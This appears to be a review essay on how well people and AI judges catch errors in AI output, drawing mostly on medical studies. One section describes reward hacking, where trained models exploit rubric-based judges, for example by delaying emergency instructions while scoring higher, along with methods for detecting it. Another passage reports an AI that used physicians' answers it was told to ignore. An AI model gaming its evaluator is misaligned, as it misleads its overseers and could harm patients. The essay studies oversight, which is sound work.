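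In a trial of 111 medical students in three groups, Teng and colleagues found that misleading explanations lowered accuracy and correct ones gave no significant benefit. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the trial, reports that the students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American licensing exam, with no AI help, reliable help, or help that sounded authoritative but was flawed. Their confidence didn't reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so a supervisor could not have found the errors by asking which answers they were unsure about. No group saw an AI answer without an explanation, so the trial can't show whether the explanations or the answers misled the students.

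### Answering before seeing the AI

If an AI's answer can mislead people, an obvious precaution is to have them commit to their own answer first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) tested this with 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to work alongside them. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis of a written case before giving their own. The others answered first, pasted the case and their answers into the AI, and could then revise those answers. In both groups, the AI could also summarize where it and the physician agreed and disagreed.

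Two doctors scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Physicians who saw the AI's output first averaged 85%, and those who answered before seeing it averaged 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI by itself scored about 87%.

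Physicians who answered first without the AI and then again with it averaged 75% on their first answers. After seeing the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. Some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

This result doesn't show which order is safer. When an AI does as well as this one, people who follow it more closely will usually score higher. Answering first is meant to protect against wrong advice, and the researchers didn't plant any. A trial with the same two workflows and a known set of errors would be a much better test.

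Other studies suggest that answering first gives only partial protection. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, wrong advice overturned a correct independent judgment in 7% of cases, although the AI improved performance overall. Time pressure made people rely more on its advice. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* reports a better balance of benefit and harm. Junior doctors read children's X-rays before seeing the AI's result, then changed 4.1% of their diagnoses from wrong to right and 1.5% from right to wrong. Recchia and colleagues' participants also answered first, and most still agreed with the AI when it was wrong. But they had been close to guessing, so they had little reason to stick to their first answer.

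Everett and colleagues found another problem with their workflow. The AI was told to ignore the physician's answers when listing its own diagnoses, but it apparently used them. In a sample of cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the physician answered first, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

The problem matters because agreement is only informative if the two opinions are independent. Suppose a doctor is right in 75% of cases, an AI is right in 85%, and their errors are unrelated. They are then both right in about 64% of cases and both wrong in about 4%, so when they agree, they are right at least 94% of the time. If the AI repeats the doctor's diagnosis, they always agree and are right 75% of the time. Real errors are partly related, because some cases are hard for everyone, so the benefit of agreement lies somewhere in between.

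*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in simulations with 61 published hospital cases and 21 versions of AI models. When the clinician's notes left out the correct diagnosis, the models were less likely to include it, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by 29.8 for the older GPT-4o. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the clinician's suggestions that experts had judged could be fatal. Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses hardly suffered. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure helped all three models the researchers tried it on. A simpler safeguard is to keep the expert's answer out of the AI's prompt until the AI has produced its own.

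Answering first also leaves a record of what the expert thought, which an organisation can use to measure how often the AI changes a decision for better or worse. Jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result, and patients may also view such doctors more favourably. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about imaginary consultations disliked doctors using AI for diagnosis, but this aversion disappeared when the doctor had formed an independent judgment first. The main drawback is that answering first takes longer, since the expert has to do the whole task before getting any help.

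### Where laypeople and clinicians agree

The two groups respond in broadly similar ways to a wrong answer with a plausible explanation. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the harm. Experience may give some protection, since Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a study in which explanations of wrong advice misled laypeople but not physicians. Spitzer and colleagues' results fit both findings, because the radiologists rejected most of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning but followed 30% of them.

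General warnings seem to do little for either group. Jain and colleagues warned raters in several places on screen that the AI's output could be misleading, but people over-relied on it anyway. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) report that this disclaimer did no better in a randomised trial with medical students. A warning that appears beside every answer doesn't help people decide which answers to doubt.

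Confidence is also a poor guide in both groups. After seeing the AI's output, the radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings, usually upwards, but changed the BI-RADS category in only 9.7%. They may have become surer because they had looked twice, and the study can't rule this out because no group took a second look without the AI. Either way, organisations shouldn't treat a reviewer's rising confidence as evidence that the review is working.

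Routing has also been proposed in medicine. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises research by Pranav Rajpurkar's team in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but showing them its results did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave its advice too little weight. The advice was most useful when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was unsure. Rajpurkar proposes that AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure. This goes further than Jain and colleagues' arrangement, and unreviewed errors would matter far more in a hospital than in a test of chatbot sentences.

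The trials with doctors did not test the display that worked best for new lay raters, which was evidence without a verdict. Spitzer, Teng, Everett and their colleagues all showed participants the AI's answer. Researchers could test this display by giving one group of doctors only the passages the AI retrieved, a second group the passages with its conclusion, and a third the passages first and the conclusion after they had committed to an answer. Some of the conclusions would need to be wrong. Some sets of passages should also leave out an important study, because a doctor who sees only the evidence the AI selected can't tell what it failed to find.

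## Sharing the work with AI auditors and other specialists

An expert who sees only the evidence that an AI selected can have a second AI search the rest. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research system designed for this. The system saves every question it investigates, along with the code, data and results, and "audit agents" can search those records. A scientist can ask where a claim in the final paper comes from, and the audit agent points to the analysis behind it.

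### One hour to find 36 errors

To test whether audit agents help people find mistakes, the researchers took an AI-written paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations and planted 36 errors in it, each misrepresenting something in the code or the research records. The researchers left out errors that were too obvious or that nobody could find in the time allowed. Eight machine-learning researchers then each had an hour to review the paper. Four had an audit agent and the full records, and the other four had only the paper and its code.

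| | Paper and code only | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The reviewers without an audit agent found one planted error between them. If they had found a second, the fourteenfold difference would have been sevenfold. Each group also had only four reviewers. Even if every reviewer with an agent beat every reviewer without one, a split that clean would happen by chance one time in 35.

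The comparison group was not allowed to use any AI tools, although many researchers would normally ask a coding assistant about unfamiliar code. The experiment therefore shows that having both an AI and the full records is better than having neither, but it does not show how much each contributes. The records seem to matter a good deal, since Luo and colleagues' AI auditor did little better than guessing until it had the logs and code.

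Even with an audit agent, reviewers missed about 90% of the planted errors. AI auditors working alone did far better on a different test, in which Queen and colleagues gave them 50 claims from a report on classifying stars, 25 of them falsified. The best auditor model scored 0.965 on F1 when it had the research records and 0.268 when it didn't. F1 combines the share of false claims the model caught with the share of the claims it flagged that were actually false.

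These results aren't directly comparable, because the papers, the errors and the auditor models all differed. But the auditors working alone had to give a verdict on every claim, while the human reviewers had to decide what to ask about. It would be worth testing whether people find more errors when the audit agent first lists and checks every claim in the paper.

The auditors did worse when the records were less orderly. Kosmos, the AI scientist that writes up its own analyses, reported a figure of 58.7% for one claim when the correct figure was 44.3%. The correct figure was in a file that the main summary of its records referred to but did not reproduce, and the auditors noticed the error in only three of six audits. In all three audits of another system, they missed that the report had dropped a warning about using the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it.

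Audit agents also found a real fault in the protein project, where the research system had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid. An audit agent identified when this had happened, so the team could go back to an earlier version and rerun the work. But audit agents make mistakes too. One agent reported an error, then withdrew the claim after a reviewer pointed to a figure that contradicted it. The other 19 problems this group reported could be real faults in the original paper or more false alarms.

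### AI peer reviewers

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured how often an AI's criticisms of a paper are worth reading. They asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from three AI models, which could also read the papers' code and supplementary files. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it was important and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

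GPT-5.2's criticisms passed all three tests 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the human reviewer whom the scientists rated best on each paper. The other two models scored about the same as that reviewer. GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct less often than the reviewer's (86.2% compared with 92.3%), but it made up for this by raising more important points.

The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers averaged almost nine. This limit may have helped the AI reviewers by letting them leave out trivial points, although Kim and colleagues describe it as a stricter bar for the AI.

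About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised something that no human reviewer had mentioned, and 82% of those were correct. But the three AI reviewers together made only 46% of the specific criticisms that the human reviewers made. Pairs of criticisms from different AI reviewers made the same point about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs from different human reviewers. The scientists noticed that the AI reviewers often didn't know the conventions of a subfield and made too much of minor issues. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should work alongside human ones, which seems right.

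Nobody knew how many errors those 82 papers contained, so the study can't show how many the reviewers missed. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to measure how many AI reviewers miss. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, so combining them helps, even though AI reviewers' comments overlap more than human reviewers' do. The scores are approximate because Litvak checked only some of the planted errors by hand and relied on another AI to decide whether a comment matched a planted error.

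Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments while catching those 71 errors. Some of the other comments probably identify real faults that were already in the papers, but someone has to work out which. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study spent 469 hours on about 3,900 ratings, or roughly seven minutes each, including time to read the papers. At that rate, an expert would need about six hours to check the 51 comments GPT-5.5 made on one paper, in a review that cost 30 cents to generate. Asking the AI for only its five most serious criticisms would cut this to about 35 minutes, though the AI would presumably miss more errors.

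All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted from one paper the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, readers can't rule out selective reporting, so a careful reviewer would ask about it.

### Calibrating an AI judge

Auditors and peer reviewers look for problems in a single piece of work, while an AI judge grades many outputs, often thousands, against written criteria. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) mention one company whose software drafts notes for more than a million medical visits a week, far more than clinicians could review. They reserve the term "judge" for checks that need interpretation. Ordinary software can check the arithmetic in a dose, but deciding whether a note captured what mattered in a visit takes judgment.

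Powerful AI models don't always score answers the way physicians do, even when given the marking criteria. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with physicians who had scored the same answers. On one set of diagnostic cases with a 19-point marking scheme, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the physicians 68% of the time, but GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed only about 30% of the time. Gemini was not the best of the three on other tasks, so a hospital can't assume that a model that judges well on one task will do so on another.

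Buckley and colleagues trained a smaller model, PrecepTron, to score answers as a particular group of physicians would. They adjusted the model using scores the physicians had given to a set of answers. Most of those scores were high, so they repeated the low-scoring examples during training to keep the model from simply giving the most common scores. They then tested it on cases it had not seen.

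For the diagnostic cases, training on 93 scored answers to just two cases raised PrecepTron's agreement with the physicians from 46% to 61%, while the physicians agreed with each other 67% of the time. On published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, its agreement with physicians rose from 82% to 92%, the same rate at which physicians agreed with each other. PrecepTron can run on a single graphics chip inside a hospital, so patient data don't have to leave the building. The researchers also had it rescore the answers from five published studies, including Goh and colleagues' trial of physicians with GPT-4, and its scores reproduced the main findings.

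The 92% agreement rate comes from a lenient measure. The scale for those cases awards 0, 2, 3, 4 or 5 points, and a score counts as agreement if it is within one point of the physicians' score. A judge that gave every answer a 4 would count as agreeing with every physician score of 3 or above.

PrecepTron also copies any flaws in how its physicians mark. The researchers used it to grade GPT-5's answers as they revealed each case in stages, because grading them by hand would have taken far too long. After seeing about 40 words or fewer, GPT-5 included the right diagnosis among its ten in 42% of the published cases but ranked it first in only 12%. A marking scheme that gives credit for any place on the list may therefore reward good guesses more than good reasoning, and a judge trained on it will do the same.

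### Why judges miss omissions

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges notice when a clinical note leaves something out. The researchers started with notes that matched the transcript of a consultation, then made copies with one error each by removing, adding or changing a fact. A judge then read the transcript and scored both versions. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would give the flawed note the lower score about half the time, counting each tie as half.

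The researchers tried eight versions of the judge. These scored the flawed note lower than the correct copy 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or a change, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. In practice, a judge has no correct copy to compare with. Working from single notes, the version that did best on omissions flagged 8.3% of the notes with something missing, barely more than the 6.5% of complete notes it flagged.

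Fox and colleagues' explanation is that the judge can check a false statement against the transcript, but an omission gives it nothing to check. Neither telling the judge to check for completeness nor asking it eight times helped much. It helped more to have the judge first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one was in the note. The more sensitive of two versions of this method caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

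That detection rate is still poor. In the earlier study of AI scribes, physicians found accidental omissions in 18% of notes. At that rate, 180 of 1,000 notes would have omissions, and this judge would catch about 66 of them, miss 114 and wrongly flag 51 complete ones. The judge's rates also come from a benchmark, and Fox and colleagues had to recalibrate it for notes from real products.

People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, whether they were omissions or false statements. The comparison is rough because the task was different, but it suggests a sensible way to divide the work. The AI could check the note's statements against the transcript, and the clinician, who was at the visit, could concentrate on finding what the note should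 have included.

An AI judge can agree with clinicians overall and still miss the most dangerous answers. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an evaluation of advice on children's health in which AI judges broadly agreed with physicians when both used a graded safety scale. But when the judges had to pass or fail each answer, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers physicians had rated unsafe.

### When a system is tuned to its judge

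Developers also use judges to improve AI systems. They might train a model to get higher scores, or try 50 versions of a prompt and keep the one that scores best. Either way, they favour outputs that the judge scores highly, which can include outputs with errors it misses. If an AI scribe sometimes leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, and the judge misses the omission, selecting for high scores may not fix it and may even make it more common.

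In a medical example from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a model to satisfy a rubric, or list of marking criteria, and compared its answers with those of the untrained model. AI judges using a rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without a rubric, the same kinds of AI judge preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. No physician determined which judges were right, but Abou Mrad and colleagues report that the judges without a rubric rated the trained model's answers lower for factual correctness.

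Abou Mrad and colleagues also describe *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), in which the judge added up points for each item in a medical answer. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and make up the lost points with extra advice. A patient reading such an answer might act too late, but the total score would not show this. The experiments that Jr. AI Scientist invented to satisfy an AI reviewer may be another example.

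A second judge can give some warning. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a procedure in which researchers pause every 20 training steps and have both the training judge and a stronger model from a different company grade the same answers. If the training judge's scores pull ahead of the stronger model's, the system is probably learning to suit the training judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead built judges with known biases so that they could see when a model began to exploit those biases.

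Two judges can miss the same errors, though, and omissions are likely to be among them. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want clinicians to compare the old and new versions on cases not used in development, without knowing which version is which. They cite a prompt meant to make medical AI less overconfident. It reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one judge, but by 13.1 according to a judge from another model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by between 2 and 58 points, depending on the model, but a team that looked only at the first judge's safety score would have adopted it.

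### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions are beyond any single expert. A cardiologist, for example, may know that an illness is not a heart disease but be unable to identify it. Yin and colleagues worked out how to use such partial knowledge to estimate how often an AI is right. In their method, each question has K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For every question, the organisation picks one specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer is in that person's field. If the specialist says no, the organisation rules out the answer in that field.

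Let A be the AI's accuracy. When the AI is right, the ruled-out option is never the one it chose. When the AI is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options. The ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of these, so it matches the AI's choice with probability 1/(K − 1). If r is the share of the AI's answers that specialists ruled out, then

r = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

Rearranging this gives

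A = 1 − (K − 1) × r

Suppose a hospital has 400 cases, each with four possible diagnoses, and asks one randomly chosen specialist about each case. In about 100 cases, the specialist will be the right one and will say yes. In the other 300, the specialist will rule out one diagnosis. If the AI chose the ruled-out diagnosis in 20 of those 300 cases, r is 6.7% and the AI's estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.067, or 80%.

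The margin of error is about 8.5 percentage points, compared with 4.5 if the hospital knew the right answer to all 300. To get the same precision from ruled-out options, it would need

1 + (K − 2) / A

times as many cases, which is 3.5 times as many here. The method gets much less efficient with more options and a weaker AI. With 16 options and an AI that is right 20% of the time, it takes 71 times as many cases. The hospital can also use the 100 cases in which the specialist said yes. Combining both sets, with more weight on the more precise estimate, reduces the margin of error to about 6 points.

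A hospital testing a single AI could do better still by asking the specialist in whichever field the AI chose. The specialist's yes or no would show whether the AI was right, and 400 replies would give a margin of error of about 4 points. Choosing specialists at random instead lets the hospital use the same replies to test any number of AI systems. It also keeps the specialists from learning the AI's answer, so the answer can't influence them.

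The formula assumes that each question has exactly one right answer among the options, that specialists are chosen at random and that they are never wrong about their own field. If specialists wrongly rejected just 10% of the cases in their own field, the estimate in the example would fall from 80% to about 73%. The estimate would also be too low if the hospital sent each case to the specialist who seemed most relevant, because the ruled-out options would then tend to be the plausible wrong answers that an AI is most likely to choose.

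Yin and colleagues used simulated specialists instead of real ones, generating the replies that perfect specialists would have given to questions with known answers. On a set of medical abstracts sorted by type of disease, the accuracy estimated from ruled-out options was 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from ordinary labels. This confirms that the mathematics works, but does not show that real specialists would be accurate enough.

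The method also says little about any one patient, because the specialist usually rules out a diagnosis that the AI did not choose.

### Debate

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each AI is meant to expose the other's mistakes. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one AI argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate helped people more than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In 2024, Khan and colleagues got a similar result with AI debaters. Recchia and colleagues note that Khan's team also found that more capable consultants made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often.

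The most recent human trial is somewhat encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people recruited online. The questions covered little-known science and technology, and about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

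By those percentages, 38 of 92 people were right before the debate and 53 after it. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 57.6% accuracy after the debate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so people who had read a debate may still have done no better than guessing. When the researchers combined people's answers in a vote that gave confident answers more weight, accuracy reached 65.3%. Having people discuss the debate in groups added nothing. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 became more accurate after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 apparently became less accurate.

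The people in this trial were not experts in the topics, and there seems to be no published trial of debate in which domain experts were the judges. Experts might use a debate differently, because they can check the debaters' claims. In an earlier trial about COVID-19, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the judges had no access to the sources, so they had to rely on the arguments. In the brain-bleed example, an AI arguing for surgery would have a reason to point out that the trials cited against it had tested early open surgery, and the doctor could confirm that from the trial reports.

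## Matching guidance to skill and training the expert

Help that suits the laypeople who judged those debates may not suit someone who knows the field. In teaching, detailed guidance that helps a beginner can be useless or even harmful to someone who has already learned the skill, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. If the effect also applies to checking AI outputs, an explanation that helps a junior reviewer could make a senior reviewer's judgments worse.

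### Why guidance can get in an expert's way

The usual explanation involves working memory, which holds what people are currently thinking about and can handle only a few new items at once. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, explains that experts get around this limit with schemas, organised patterns stored in long-term memory. For example, a cardiologist sees chest pain, sweating and an aching left arm as one familiar pattern, while a new student sees three separate facts.

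A beginner without the right schema has to search for a solution by trial and error, which quickly fills working memory. Written guidance can take the place of the missing schema. An expert already knows what to do, but still has to read the same guidance and reconcile it with that knowledge. This takes up working memory the expert could have used on the problem.

In 2003, Kalyuga, Ayres, Chandler and Sweller reviewed the early experiments. In some, trade apprentices learned from technical diagrams. Oksa, Kalyuga and Chandler (2009) recount in *Expertise reversal effect in using explanatory notes for readers of Shakespearean text* that explanations alongside the diagrams helped the apprentices at first, but after intensive training, those who saw only the diagrams did better.

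Oksa and colleagues looked for the same effect in literature. They gave 20 students at a Sydney high school the speech in which Othello prepares to kill Desdemona. Ten students got the original text, and ten got a version with a modern English explanation under each line. Both groups had averaged 2.2 out of 8 on a test of their prior knowledge of the play. After seven minutes of reading, they answered ten questions. The students with the explanations understood the speech better and found it easier. When Shakespeare experts read the same material, those with the explanations did worse than those without.

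The experts said afterwards that the notes were redundant, which fits the working-memory account. But the notes also reduced each metaphor to a single meaning, even where scholars recognise several. Perhaps the experts did worse partly because the notes were cruder than their own understanding. An AI explanation that mentions only one possible diagnosis could affect a doctor in the same way.

The effect is well established in education. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues of 60 studies and almost 6,000 people. People who knew little about a subject learned more with a lot of support (a standardised difference of 0.505), while people who knew more learned more with less support (0.428 in the other direction). The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

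Reviewing an AI's output differs from learning a subject, though, and these studies define "expert" narrowly. For Kalyuga, an expert is anyone who can fluently perform a particular kind of task, so even a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper. By that definition, a senior cardiologist checking an AI's claim about a skin disease may be a novice.

### Two claims about experts

Expertise reversal is different from the claim that experts are better at resisting bad advice, though people often confuse the two. Either could be true without the other, so they need different tests.

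| Claim | What to compare | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise reversal | Correct advice with and without an explanation | The explanation helps novices and does nothing for experts, or harms them |
| Resistance to bad advice | Wrong advice and no advice | Novices lose more accuracy than experts |

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that is relevant to both claims. According to Columbia DBMI, *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 under a different title. The participants were 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians, who are not skin specialists.

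Members of the public looked at 12 photos and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI got ten of them right. The physicians listed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin conditions, and the AI was right about 79% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from a language model. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed with the AI's help.

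| What people saw | Public, AI right | Public, AI wrong | Public, all photos | Physicians, all photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 |
| Written explanation as well | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 |

The written explanation led members of the public to follow the AI more closely, whether it was right or wrong. This helped overall because the AI was usually right. By these figures, the explanation would have been better than the prediction alone as long as the AI was wrong less than about 42% of the time.

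Physicians, by contrast, "performed best when given only a model's prediction", according to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Expertise reversal predicts this, but the gap of 8.1 points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better). The physicians also weren't experts in Kalyuga's sense, since without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so under the theory an explanation should have helped them. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists, who were working in their own specialty, gained most when they saw step-by-step reasoning. So there is little evidence so far that expertise reversal applies to AI explanations.

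Xu and colleagues also report that wrong predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, and they describe the physicians as resilient. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall far. If the cases the AI got wrong were about as hard as the rest, a physician who copied every wrong prediction would have lost only about 11 percentage points on them, while a member of the public, who was right about 70% of the time unaided, could have lost about 70. Some deference also wouldn't show up in these results, because replacing one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis doesn't change a physician's accuracy. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong answer would be more informative.

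The researchers also gave the same task to 320 medical students. They classed anyone who was never right when the AI was wrong as "deferential". The share of deferential people was about 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). This is some evidence that experience helps, but a student who ignores the AI and still gets those cases wrong also counts as deferential, so the measure partly reflects skill.

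The clearest evidence that experience protects reviewers is still Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, in which very experienced radiologists rejected many more wrong suggestions than inexperienced radiologists did. But experience doesn't always help. Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss things their automated systems had not flagged.

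### Whether experience predicts who benefits

A hospital might want to give AI help only to the radiologists who will benefit from it. Yu, Moehring and colleagues tested whether a hospital could identify these radiologists in advance in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024). In their data, 140 radiologists estimated the probability of various findings on chest X-rays, from 0 to 100, with and without AI. The researchers measured how much closer each radiologist's estimates came to the correct ones with AI.

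The half of the radiologists who benefited most improved by 0.472 points on average, while the other half got worse by 0.357, so an ideal predictor would separate two groups that differ by about 0.83 points. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit more. The group expected from these factors to benefit less improved by 0.091 points, and the group expected to benefit more improved by 0.070.

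Radiologists' skill without AI also did not predict how much AI helped them. Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another. A radiologist who has bad luck on some cases will usually do better on the same cases the next time, with or without AI, so measuring both on the same cases makes unlucky radiologists look like weak ones whom the AI has helped. When Yu and colleagues deliberately used the same cases for both, they found a strong but false relationship between skill and improvement.

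A similar problem may affect one of Xu and colleagues' findings. They report that deferential members of the public were less accurate before seeing the AI's advice (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others), and conclude that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. But the photos used to classify people as deferential were also among the 12 used to measure their initial accuracy. The 6.7-point gap is less than one photo out of 12, so this overlap could explain much of it.

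Other research suggests that less experienced readers do gain more from AI. The review *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* compared readers by experience in 13 studies, and found that the less experienced gained more in several of them. In one, 18 readers looked for lung nodules, and with AI, those with under five years' experience became about as good at detecting them as those with ten years or more. But many of the studies had only one reader at a given level of experience.

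Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of right and wrong predictions together, so their result is also consistent with the evidence that experienced readers resist bad advice. Suppose a right suggestion raises a novice's accuracy by 10 points and a wrong one lowers it by 50, while an expert gains 3 points or loses 15. If one suggestion in six is wrong, the average effect is zero for both, even though the novice is much more likely to follow a wrong suggestion.

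An organisation should therefore test reviewers on the task they will perform, including some wrong outputs, rather than rely on job titles or years of service. The results can also help it decide how much guidance to give. Xu and colleagues suggest giving clinicians a short explanation in routine cases and more evidence when their diagnosis differs from the AI's. That seems sensible, but the experiment did not test it.

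### How well young doctors find errors

*Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025) suggests where training has to start. The researchers collected questionnaires from 142 doctors training in general practice at four Chinese hospitals and analysed 137. They had GPT-4o answer 386 medical exam questions, and senior doctors identified 87 responses with a wrong answer or explanation. The trainees then judged a selection of responses, half right and half wrong.

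The trainees typically accepted 86% of the right responses and 74% of the wrong ones. The paper calls the 74% a "false alarm" rate because it treats spotting a right response as the goal. For a reviewer looking for errors, the detection rate is 26% and the false-alarm rate is 14%. Overall, the trainees judged 55% of the responses correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The trainees therefore had a slight ability to tell good responses from bad ones, but not enough to be useful reviewers. About 22.5% of GPT-4o's responses to the full exam contained an error. In 1,000 such responses, the trainees would catch about 59 of the 225 errors and reject about 109 good responses, so roughly two out of three of their objections would be mistaken.

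The researchers left out five questionnaires "with all correct answers", which could mean that the respondents had perfect scores or that they ticked "correct" every time. In either case, including them would have changed the average by less than two points.

The trainees were least accurate on questions that required them to evaluate a clinical situation, but the paper reports that they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones on these questions than on simple factual ones. Both can be true because GPT-4o got only 30.4% of the evaluation questions right, so people who accept most of what they read will do badly on them even if they can spot some of the errors.

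### Teaching people about AI in general

The paper recommends better AI literacy, meaning general knowledge of how AI works and where it goes wrong, but it did not test a course. Its survey results give the idea mixed support. Trainees who used AI often were stricter about accepting its responses, but those who thought they understood AI well were more lenient. Only about 11 trainees (8%) were frequent users, and their strictness doesn't show that they were better at finding errors.

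In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, doctors still followed some wrong AI advice after 20 hours of AI training, though the trial had no untrained group for comparison. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, an older review, concludes that automation bias affects both beginners and experts and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

Training might still reduce the bias without eliminating it, but bias may not be the main problem. Sánchez notes that gaps in medical knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as cognitive biases do, and that courses that only address biases have had inconsistent results. Even a suspicious doctor can't spot a wrong dose without knowing the right one. A refresher course on the diseases they review might therefore help doctors as much as a lecture on language models.

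### Practice with an AI that fails

The best evidence for any kind of training comes from experiments with simulated industrial plants. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some of them experienced the system missing faults, while the others were only told that it might fail.

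People who had experienced the misses monitored the plant more carefully and made fewer errors of omission. However, they checked the system's diagnoses no more carefully and accepted wrong ones just as often. They had apparently learned only that the alarm could fail.

Another experiment with 24 people and a similar simulation also found that seeing failures during training made people check the system's advice more thoroughly, though they still did not check everything. Both experiments used small groups, and nobody had to assess fluent prose. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with such a system before it failed, and found that failures affected people more strongly than good experiences did.

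This suggests that experience of failure can help reviewers in ways a general warning can't, and that they should practise on every kind of error they are supposed to catch. Someone who will check AI-drafted clinical notes needs to see notes with invented symptoms and notes with an important symptom missing. Practising only on invented symptoms might not make them any better at noticing omissions.

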